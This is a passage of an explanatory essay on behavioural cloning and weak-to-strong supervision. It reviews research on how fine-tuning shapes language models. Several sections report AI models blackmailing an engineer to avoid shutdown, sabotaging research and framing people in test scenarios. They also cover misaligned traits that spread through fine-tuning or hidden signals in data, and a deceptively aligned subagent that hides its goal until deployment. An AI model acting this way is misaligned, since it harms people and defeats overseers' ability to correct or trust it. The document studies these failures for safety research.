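### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

Changing the labels can remove a systematic error that averaging would not. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a neural network that predicts from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reports. A more obvious label would have been radiologists' grade of arthritis severity. Researchers developed the standard grading scale decades ago by studying white British populations.

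Among 4,172 patients in the United States, Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain than the others on a 100-point scale. The gap fell only to 9.7 points between patients whose X-rays had the same grade, which suggested that most of the extra pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress. It fell to 6.1 points between patients for whom the network predicted the same pain score. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap, and the network's prediction from the same images accounted for 43%.

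So the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the grades didn't reflect. A clone of the radiologists would have learned to leave those signs out of its grades too. Pooling the opinions of many radiologists wouldn't have helped, because they all use the same scale.

The contrast is imperfect because the researchers also tuned the network to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, so it learned from experts as well as from patients. The network also explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. Reported pain is the right label only if the question is how much a knee hurts. A surgeon wants to know whether an operation would help, and these data don't show that.

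The choice of training patients mattered as well as the choice of label. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

Goldberg's formulas were much simpler than the people they copied. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the opposite case, in which the clone is more capable than the expert. They wanted to know how people might supervise future AI systems that know more than they do. Since no such systems were available to test, they used a small language model in place of the person:

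1. Fine-tune a small model on right answers. This is the *supervisor*, the expert in this experiment.
2. Let the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model on those labels. This is the *student*, the clone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on the right answers, to see how well it could have done.

Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy in step 3 − supervisor's accuracy)

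If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the model from step 3 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that model. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, so it would recover none of the gap.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended on the task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results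 were weakest for predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, where students usually recovered about 10%. Developers use models that make this kind of prediction to train chatbots, so this task is the closest to the problem that motivated the work.

These gains need a different explanation from those of the psychologists' formulas. A person may rate the same patient differently on two days, but a fixed model always gives the same output for the same input. The supervisor's errors are therefore all systematic, and an ideal clone with unlimited data would reproduce all of them. Burns and colleagues point out that simply fitting the labels should then recover none of the gap.

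In practice, the students saw a limited number of labels and had already learned much in pretraining. A large model that can already tell whether a film review is favourable needs only a few examples to learn that this is the task. It would need many more to learn which unusual sentences confuse a small model. On several of the language tasks, showing the largest models five correct examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct answers, which is some evidence that the larger models already knew most of what they needed.

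### Signs of copying

Burns and colleagues also found that agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. That can only happen if the student copies some of the supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%. They can both be right on at most 70%, so they must both be wrong on at least 15%, which is half of the supervisor's errors. The student can still be more accurate than the supervisor if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

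When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, even during its first pass through the data. Ordinary memorisation can't explain this, because the student hadn't yet seen any example twice. It seems to have learned the intended task first and the supervisor's errors later. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but a developer in this situation wouldn't have the right answers needed to find that moment. Stopping when the student best fitted the supervisor's labels still recovered 10 points less than stopping at the best moment.

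Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. This is surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels, including their errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data. In their initial experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

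They then tried to discourage copying by adding a second term, the *confidence loss*, to the training loss. It reinforces the student's own predictions, including those that contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student's agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the right answers better than the labels it had trained on.

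The extra accuracy came from what the student had learned in pretraining, since the labels were the same as before. The confidence loss should therefore help only when the student's own predictions are better than the supervisor's. The results are consistent with this. The loss made smaller students slightly worse, and it sometimes had little effect or did harm when the supervisor and student were similar in size.

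Burns and colleagues give two reasons why people supervising a more capable system might get worse results than the small models that acted as supervisors in their experiments. First, a large language model is trained on a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it could copy them much more easily than a small model's mistakes. It might then become the human simulator described earlier. Second, the students may have had an unfair advantage because their pretraining text already contained people's answers to similar questions. It could not contain such answers to problems that no human can solve.

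### Errors that the student cannot represent

Later theory identifies a kind of error that a student won't copy even with unlimited data. Suppose a supervisor predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. Mild cases actually stay 7 days and severe cases 13. The supervisor exaggerates the effect of severity, so it starts from 6 days for mild cases and 14 for severe ones. It then wrongly adds 2 days for patients who arrive at night and subtracts 2 for those who arrive during the day.

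If all four combinations are equally common, the supervisor's average squared error is 5, of which 1 comes from the mistake about severity and 4 from the mistake about arrival times.

Now suppose a student's formula includes severity but not the time of arrival. Half of the severe cases are labelled 16 and half are labelled 12, so the student minimises its squared error by predicting the average, 14. Similarly, it predicts 6 for mild cases. It is always wrong by one day, so its squared error is 1. It has copied all of the expert's mistake about severity but none of the mistake about arrival times.

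Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the general rule for students of this kind, extending a 2024 result by Moses Charikar and colleagues:

supervisor's error = error within the student's reach + error outside it

student's error = error within the student's reach + *A*

Here *A* is the error the student would have even if it trained on the right answers. In the hospital example it is zero, because the true length of stay depends only on severity. The student beats the supervisor whenever the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot copy is larger than *A*.

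The theory describes a student that can only adjust how it combines a fixed set of features, as when a developer trains just the last layer of a pretrained network. A strong model's features may suit the real task very well but be unable to reproduce a weak model's peculiar mistakes. When a developer trains the whole network on plenty of data, the student can represent much more, and the theory is only a rough guide.

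### When more labels make the student worse

A student can benefit in this way without having better features than its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a supervisor and student that are the same kind of linear model, trained by the same method until they fit their data exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy measurements of the truth, and the student learns only from the supervisor's predictions. The student can still be more accurate than the supervisor, but only if the number of labels is in the right range.

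This happens because the model has more parameters than the student has labels. Many parameter settings would fit the labels perfectly, and the training method picks the smallest. A student with 100 labels can then vary in only 100 independent directions, too few to reproduce the supervisor completely. The student misses much of what the supervisor got right if it has too few labels, and also picks up the noise in what the supervisor learned if it has too many. In between, it can keep more of the truth than of the noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi derive the exact range, and for some noise levels there are two separate ranges.

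They also consider a student with more features than the supervisor. If labels are scarcer than features, the student again beats the supervisor only within a limited range. If features are scarcer, extra labels help, but the student can beat the supervisor only if it has more than a certain number of features.

These are linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more labels from the supervisor eventually eliminated the student's advantage. When a supervisor's errors are fixed, more labels make them easier to learn, whereas more labels from the doctor who slips at random make the slips easier to ignore.

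### The most accurate expert may not be the best to copy

Suppose a hospital can train a model to imitate one of two doctors. The first makes random errors on 10% of patients, and the second has a habit that leads to the wrong decision for 5%. The second doctor is more accurate. But with enough data, a clone that outputs its most likely label will be wrong for almost no patients if it was trained on the first doctor, and for 5% if it was trained on the second.

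Li and Cai show that something similar can happen when all the errors are systematic. In their example, *A* is 2 and the supervisor's squared error is 5, of which 4 lies outside the student's reach. The student's error is then 1 + 2 = 3. If 4 lay within the student's reach and 1 outside it, the supervisor would be just as accurate, but the student's error would be 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

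Li and Cai prove that weighting several supervisors' labels by each supervisor's accuracy can be a very bad choice. Knowing every supervisor's accuracy and how their errors are related isn't enough to find the best weights, because those also depend on which errors the student can learn. In the worst cases, the avoidable part of the student's error can be any number of times larger than with the best weights.

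The developer can't discover this by training many students and comparing their outputs without the right answers. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which only the right answers differ; the supervisors' labels and the students' predictions are the same in both. Copying a certain supervisor increases the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and reduces it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other.

Some right answers are therefore necessary, but perhaps not many. In this theory, the expected extra error from choosing the wrong weights is at most proportional to the number of supervisors minus one, divided by the number of right answers. This limit doesn't grow with the size of the student, so checking a modest sample could be enough to decide between a few experts. The results assume squared error and a linear student, and all the experiments use artificial data. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy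 is misleading in practice.

### Filtering out the errors

A developer who can predict which labels are wrong can also remove them before the student sees them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this with a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity as it finishes an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. They train this network, the *trust function*, on questions with known answers, then use it on questions without them. The student learns only from the labels with the highest scores.

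For general-knowledge questions, the trust function was trained on one multiple-choice test and applied to five others. The supervisor was a small Qwen3 model that averaged 52.6% on these five, and the largest student was a Qwen3 model more than 20 times its size. That student scored 79.4% before any training, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen labels from the supervisor, 87.1% after training on labels filtered by the trust function, and 87.0% after training on the correct answers.

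Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that the student recovered 101% of the possible gain with filtering and 87% without it, measured from the untrained student's score. Burns and colleagues measure from the supervisor's score. By that method, the student would have recovered 97% of the gap even without filtering, because it started so far ahead of its supervisor. So percentages from the two papers aren't comparable.

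The results were more striking on chess puzzles, where the same student solved 38.1% after training on the weak supervisor's unfiltered labels, 44.1% after training on its filtered labels, and 39.9% after training on the same number of official solutions. Most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles, since the student still solved 43.6% when the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official ones. In some of the few cases where the two moves differed, a chess engine rated the supervisor's move higher.

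The filter favoured easier puzzles, but choosing equally easy puzzles without checking the labels gave only 35.9%, so an easier training set doesn't explain the result for this student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried a chain in which each student supervised the next larger one, with filtering at every step, and the final student solved 48.2%. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a chain without a trust function had also helped with chess, but only slightly with the language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

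Filtering worked less well with a different family of models, OLMo2. The largest student solved 41.5% of the chess puzzles after filtering, compared with 54.5% when it trained on the official solutions. The trust functions also became less reliable when the researchers applied them to a different kind of task, for instance going from multiple-choice questions to chess.

A trust function learns to recognise wrong answers from cases where the right answer is known, so it is most useful when right answers are available for similar cases but not for the ones of interest. A hospital can't read a doctor's internal activity, but it could train a model on past diagnoses to predict from a patient's file when the doctor is likely to be wrong, and then leave those diagnoses out of the clone's training data. That would remove many of the wrong labels for patients without chest pain, but the clone would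 still need some correct labels for such patients, and this doctor's files contain very few.

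## What language models learn from demonstrations beyond the demonstrated answers

A language model has already learned to imitate a wide range of writers before it is fine-tuned. A few thousand demonstrations can therefore change its behaviour beyond the demonstrated answers by bringing out abilities it already has. They can also have almost no effect on prompts unlike those in the training data.

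When a change spreads beyond the demonstrated answers, the model may have learned a *habit*, such as sounding confident on every topic. It may have learned a *persona*, a character whose traits go together, so that training one trait brings out the others. Or it may have started to pursue an *objective*, choosing actions for their results. Most of the evidence so far is about habits and personas.

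### Style without knowledge

Several groups fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim with GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They used up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly from ChatGPT conversations posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the copies' responses as equal or better.

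Tests with right answers gave a very different picture. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%:

| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on general ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| After fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The clones picked up ChatGPT's style from the general conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained clone did so 81% of the time. Two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt matched in this way 83% of the time. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One clone answered a question about machine learning with an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but got the content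 completely wrong, which crowd workers without expertise could easily miss.

ChatGPT's answers depended on facts that LLaMA didn't have, much as a doctor may react to a patient's pallor when the files don't record it. If LLaMA trains on the answer "1988" to a question it can't answer, it may memorise that one fact, but the only pattern it can apply to other questions is to give a definite date. Gudibande and colleagues warn that copying a more knowledgeable model may therefore train the clone to guess. In their tests, using a larger base model improved accuracy, but training on more conversations didn't.

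The factual training set had only about 6,000 examples, too few to cover most of the facts in the test. It probably taught the models to use what they already knew and to give short answers, which the strict scoring required. Some of the drop after training on conversations may also come from the scoring.

The clones also wrote less toxic text, because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to be both accurate and harmless. A clone can learn to decline without knowing anything new, so the clones came closer to behaving harmlessly than to answering accurately.

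### Copying the reasoning as well

Later clones did much better when the demonstrations included the expert's reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1, most of which contained long worked solutions. One of these models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning, without R1's solutions, and it solved 47.0%.

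Behavioural cloning suits mathematics better than general knowledge. A worked solution shows steps from question to answer that the clone can reuse on other problems, but nobody can deduce from first principles who won a baseball final. DeepSeek's clones also started from base models stronger than LLaMA.

The final answers in the demonstrations may matter little. Dacheng Li and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), found that training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered a model's accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. The model seems to have learned how to organise long reasoning, a habit that carries over to new problems. Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates an ability or brings out one the model already had, and the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning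 for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies on both sides.

### Memorising a rule

An influential paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), compared training on demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own responses and training reinforces those that earn a reward. The comparison used tasks whose rules could be changed, and the results favoured reinforcement learning. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through real city streets. The model answered with compass directions such as "northeast" in training, but had to answer with turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the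 current rule.

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on demonstrations to get a starting model. They then gave one copy more fine-tuning and another copy reinforcement learning, with equal computing power. The scores under the test rule were:

| | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in words | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
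| Card game, with pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Card scores are the share of games solved, and navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct. A change in appearance had similar effects. When training used only black cards, reinforcement learning raised the score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more fine-tuning instead lowered it to 13.7%.

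Here too, the same labels fit different rules, because "a king is 10" and "a king is whatever the prompt gives" lead to the same answers when the prompt never changes. But reinforcement learning also used a single rule, so its rewards didn't distinguish between the two either. It may have done better because it reinforces responses that the model already writes, which leaves more of the model's earlier abilities intact. In navigation, the fall from 80.8% to 1.3% means that the model lost an ability it started with, and didn't just fail to learn a new one.

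The model trained by reinforcement learning also had an automatic checker that reported mistakes, after which the model could try again. With one check per problem, training improved its score on the card game's test rule by only 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 for ten checks. Reinforcement learning also needed cloning first. Without any fine-tuning, the base model's answers were too rambling to score, and every attempt at reinforcement learning failed.

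Several replies argue that the demonstrations were to blame rather than the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the failure to training prompts that always had the same instructions. Fine-tuning with varied instructions produced models that could follow new ones. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder problems, such as games with five cards instead of four, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations had no long reasoning, and that many such comparisons measure whether training damages old abilities rather than whether it adds new ones.

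In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue that comparisons between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can be unfair, because fine-tuning often uses far fewer attempted solutions. When they gave both methods the same number, Qwen models generalised equally well after either. When the solutions also came from a careful mixture of sources, fine-tuning did better. Their explanation is that larger datasets include more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and that these carry over to new problems.

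A change to the loss can also help. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the demonstrated token. Its slope has size 1/*p*, so training pushes about 90 times as hard on a token with a probability of 1% as on one with a probability of 90%. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each token's loss by its probability, which cancels the factor of 1/*p*, and reports better results on mathematics and programming. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this factor as a hidden reward, one of the mathematical links between fine-tuning and reward learning. Improbable tokens include the quirks of a particular demonstration, which aren't worth memorising. They also include facts that the expert knows and the model hasn't learned, so the new loss could slow down learning them.

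So cloning can teach a general rule if the demonstrations vary enough to rule out the narrow one. These experiments support this only as a claim about behaviour, because a model can apply the card rule in its prompt without having the goal of making the equation equal 24.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Sometimes the model learns a broader rule than the developer expects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning that they conflicted with what its developers and most people want. Some recommended enslaving humanity, for example, or gave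 dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

In control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a computer security class. The flawed code wasn't enough by itself, and the model apparently also responded to what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. Another control model, trained to comply with harmful requests, gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions than the insecure-code model did. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so its misalignment wasn't simply a greater willingness to comply with them.

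A common explanation is that the model learns many possible characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning favours those who would have written the demonstrations. Suppose a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to slip in a security flaw. By Bayes' rule, each example with such a flaw multiplies the odds of "malicious" by 50, so odds of 1 to 999 become about 2.5 to 1 after two examples. If the user asked for the flaw, a helpful assistant is just as likely to provide it, and the odds don't change. Fine-tuning isn't really Bayesian updating, and it can also fit the examples with a narrower rule, "write insecure code", which may be why the model behaved normally in most of its answers.

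*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and others at OpenAI, provides some direct evidence for this explanation. They found a pattern of internal activity in such models that is also strong when a model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

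The effect was weaker when Betley and colleagues used 500 different examples and repeated them, and weaker in the open models they tried. When the training data contained insecure code only after a certain trigger phrase, the model almost never gave misaligned answers without the phrase. Another model, trained on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, gave misaligned answers only when the question was formatted like the training prompts.

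This behaviour looks more like a persona than the pursuit of an objective. A model that was trying to harm people would presumably do so consistently and avoid announcing it, whereas this one made openly villainous remarks in a minority of its answers. The persona also does not match the expert's objective, because the researchers who chose the demonstrations did not want to enslave anyone.

### A preference for owls

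In the insecure-code experiment, a person could see what was wrong with the demonstrations by reading them. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can also acquire a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they fine-tuned, without the instruction, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect. Misalignment spread in the same way, even when they had removed numbers with bad associations.

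Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Here is a simplified version for a single output. Let the teacher and the student start with the same weights, and let *v* be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let *g* list how much the output rises when each weight rises slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g*·*v*, the sum of each weight's change times its effect. To reduce the squared mismatch, training moves the student's weights by a small positive multiple of (*g*·*v*)*g*. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

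(*g*·*v*)*g* · *v* = (*g*·*v*)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. This holds even when the outputs are numbers and the trait is about owls, because the same weights affect both. If the teacher got its trait from a small training step, copying the teacher's numbers moves the student in a direction that strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

The derivation requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, the weight change that best copies the numbers has no particular relation to *v*. In the experiments, the trait usually failed to pass between different kinds of model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an apparent exception, but they reportedly began from the same weights. Putting the lists in the student's prompt instead of training on them didn't pass on the trait either. The theorem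 also covers only a single small step, so only experiments can show how much of a trait passes to the student in a full training run.

So the student doesn't work out the teacher's preference from the evidence, as an analyst might estimate a doctor's *c*. If the lists contained usable evidence about owls, an unrelated model should have been able to learn from it too. In principle, a student could acquire an objective in this way if its teacher had one, but the experiments tested only favourite animals, favourite trees and misaligned answers. The effect is relevant to the common practice of training a model on text from another version of itself, but not to a doctor's clone, since a doctor's brain and a neural network don't share starting weights.

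Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied the neurons of models that had acquired traits in these ways. They compared each neuron with the same neuron before fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. This finding fits the idea that demonstrations select from what a model has already learned, and helped them find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

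### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

If bad demonstrations can bring out a bad character, good ones might bring out a good one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this with its Claude models. Anthropic had earlier put AI models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by unethical means, and some, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, then measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios that tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

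| Training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

About 10,000 demonstrations of the right action, in situations very like the test, had only a modest effect. To get responses with more ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within society's rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The responses demonstrated the same choice but gave better reasons for it. This difference remained when they made the datasets equal in size.

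The advice dataset was the most efficient, although it was the least like the test. Its users face the dilemmas and the assistant only advises them, while in the test the assistant has to act. One user in the dataset, for example, is a security engineer who wants to let an automated system make bigger decisions about a power grid without human approval.

In the final step of preparing this dataset of ethical advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, training on the advice gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%, hardly better than no training.

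Training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on a broader automated audit, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on that audit. The released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very unlike the test, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

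Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. In their experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the responses with extra instructions in its prompt, and the researchers then trained the same model on them without the instructions. Cloud and colleagues passed on a love of owls in the same way, so some of the improvement could have come through the shared weights rather than the reasons in the text. Training on equally good responses from an unrelated model would help to separate the two explanations.

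### Documents and stories about Claude

Another set of experiments used no demonstration conversations for the alignment training. With Claude's help, Kutasov and colleagues wrote many documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. They trained a base model on these texts, then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. Training on a large collection that emphasized stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The model also learned the constitution's contents better from the documents than from questions and answers containing the same information.

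The model's behaviour seems to depend on the persona it adopts. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted mostly of conversations, so when it had to act on its own, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it from science fiction. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The new documents and stories changed what the model had learned about how AI characters act.

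The persona was incomplete, because the trained models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently. Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this. A model can describe Claude's values accurately without always answering as Claude.

These answers partly support the claim that values can be read out of a model. Across many experimental models, those whose answers to open questions fitted the constitution better also blackmailed less. But a stated value is only a clue to what produces the behaviour, and written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

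The results are weaker evidence about whether Claude pursues the constitution's aims. In the blackmail scenario, a model that cares about people and one that has learned to avoid anything resembling blackmail would both refuse. Telling them apart would require situations where the usual good action has bad consequences.

### How far alignment training carries over

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in the same December 2026 update that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is consistent with this, since it describes a few datasets that worked and several that had little effect. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data on the same few scenarios, so the winning versions probably look somewhat better on those scenarios than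 they would on new ones. This makes the separate audit more informative than the fall to 1%.

Training directly against a measured problem can also have broader effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once while preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods also reduced the problem on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in audits with long conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks may have made a narrow fix harder to find, as varied instructions did in the card game.

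Later training could still undo such gains. Anthropic acknowledges that the project with automated researchers didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning after training on the constitution, and the improvement persisted. But they chose tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so their result doesn't show whether the improvement would survive long training on tasks that reward only success.

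## Whether it is safer to stop at imitation

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind think cloning is safer because it captures an expert's behaviour without the objective, which is usually considered a shortcoming. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced AI system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. A preprint was circulating by April 2024, and *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025.

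They worry much more about agents that plan over the long term to maximise a reward. Such an agent could have a reason to take control of anything that might interfere with its reward, including the people who could switch it off. A clone's training only pushes it towards doing what people do.

### The argument from human behaviour

The argument has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
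2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so its behaviour will be hard to tell from a human's.

A system that took total control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a human in both respects, so an advanced imitator would very probably not do it. This conclusion covers only extinction, because a clone that lied or stole could still be an excellent imitation of some people.

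Cohen and Hutter say that anyone who claims otherwise needs a careful argument, and they reply to six. Four of them are:

- **The Cartesian demon** (Paul Christiano, 2016): the imitator takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings are feeding it its data, and copies the harmful "mistakes" they would insert.
- **The simplicity of optimality** (David Krueger, 2019): "achieve this in the best possible way" is often simpler than "achieve this as a human would", so the imitator learns the first.
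- **Character destiny** (Gwern Branwen, 2022): the imitator comes to treat its own past actions as the start of a story about an AI that takes over, and continues the story.
- **The rational subroutine** (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023): imitating human planning requires an ability to plan, which then takes over.

Christiano and Branwen presented their scenarios only as possibilities. The disagreement is clearest in the other two arguments, about attention and deception.

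### The attention director

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a very good predictor of human behaviour may have to decide what to think about. Some part of it, which Cohen and Hutter call the *subagent*, would make these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. The subagent would try to take control of the world's resources, because such control helps with most goals and here could provide more computers to think with.

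Cohen and Hutter first point out that making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, for which taking over the world is less useful. Their main reply is that the subagent could believe either that its choices affect only the calculation in progress, which ends with a prediction, or that they change the state of a computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effect until it produces its output. The first belief is much simpler, so the subagent will probably hold it and have no reason to look for ways to influence the world.

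Cohen and Hutter argue that the more complicated belief adds complexity even if the predictor already has to understand Earth, including the computer it runs on. Their reason is that a description of Earth contains only the choices the subagent actually makes. To choose, the subagent has to compare these with choices it doesn't make, so it would also need a model of how Earth would change if the memory of one particular computer were different. That model adds complexity without improving the predictions. This is a good reason to think that training wouldn't favour the dangerous belief, though it doesn't prove that a network could never form it.

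### The imitator that is only waiting

The deceptive alignment argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Their examples were agents trained by reinforcement learning, but many people apply the argument to any kind of training, so Cohen and Hutter rewrote it for imitators. In their version, a network contains a subagent with its own goal. The subagent knows that it is in training and that training will alter it if its outputs stop looking human. It therefore imitates people perfectly until the developer deploys the network, and then pursues its goal. During training, its loss is as low as an honest imitator's, so the two are an extreme case of different rules that fit the same labels.

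Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent would need surprisingly specific beliefs: that it is a program on a machine on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that its later outputs will affect the world. It would also need a reason to regard the altered network as itself. None of this helps to predict what a human will do next, and a subagent could do its job while assuming that the world ends when the network gives its output.

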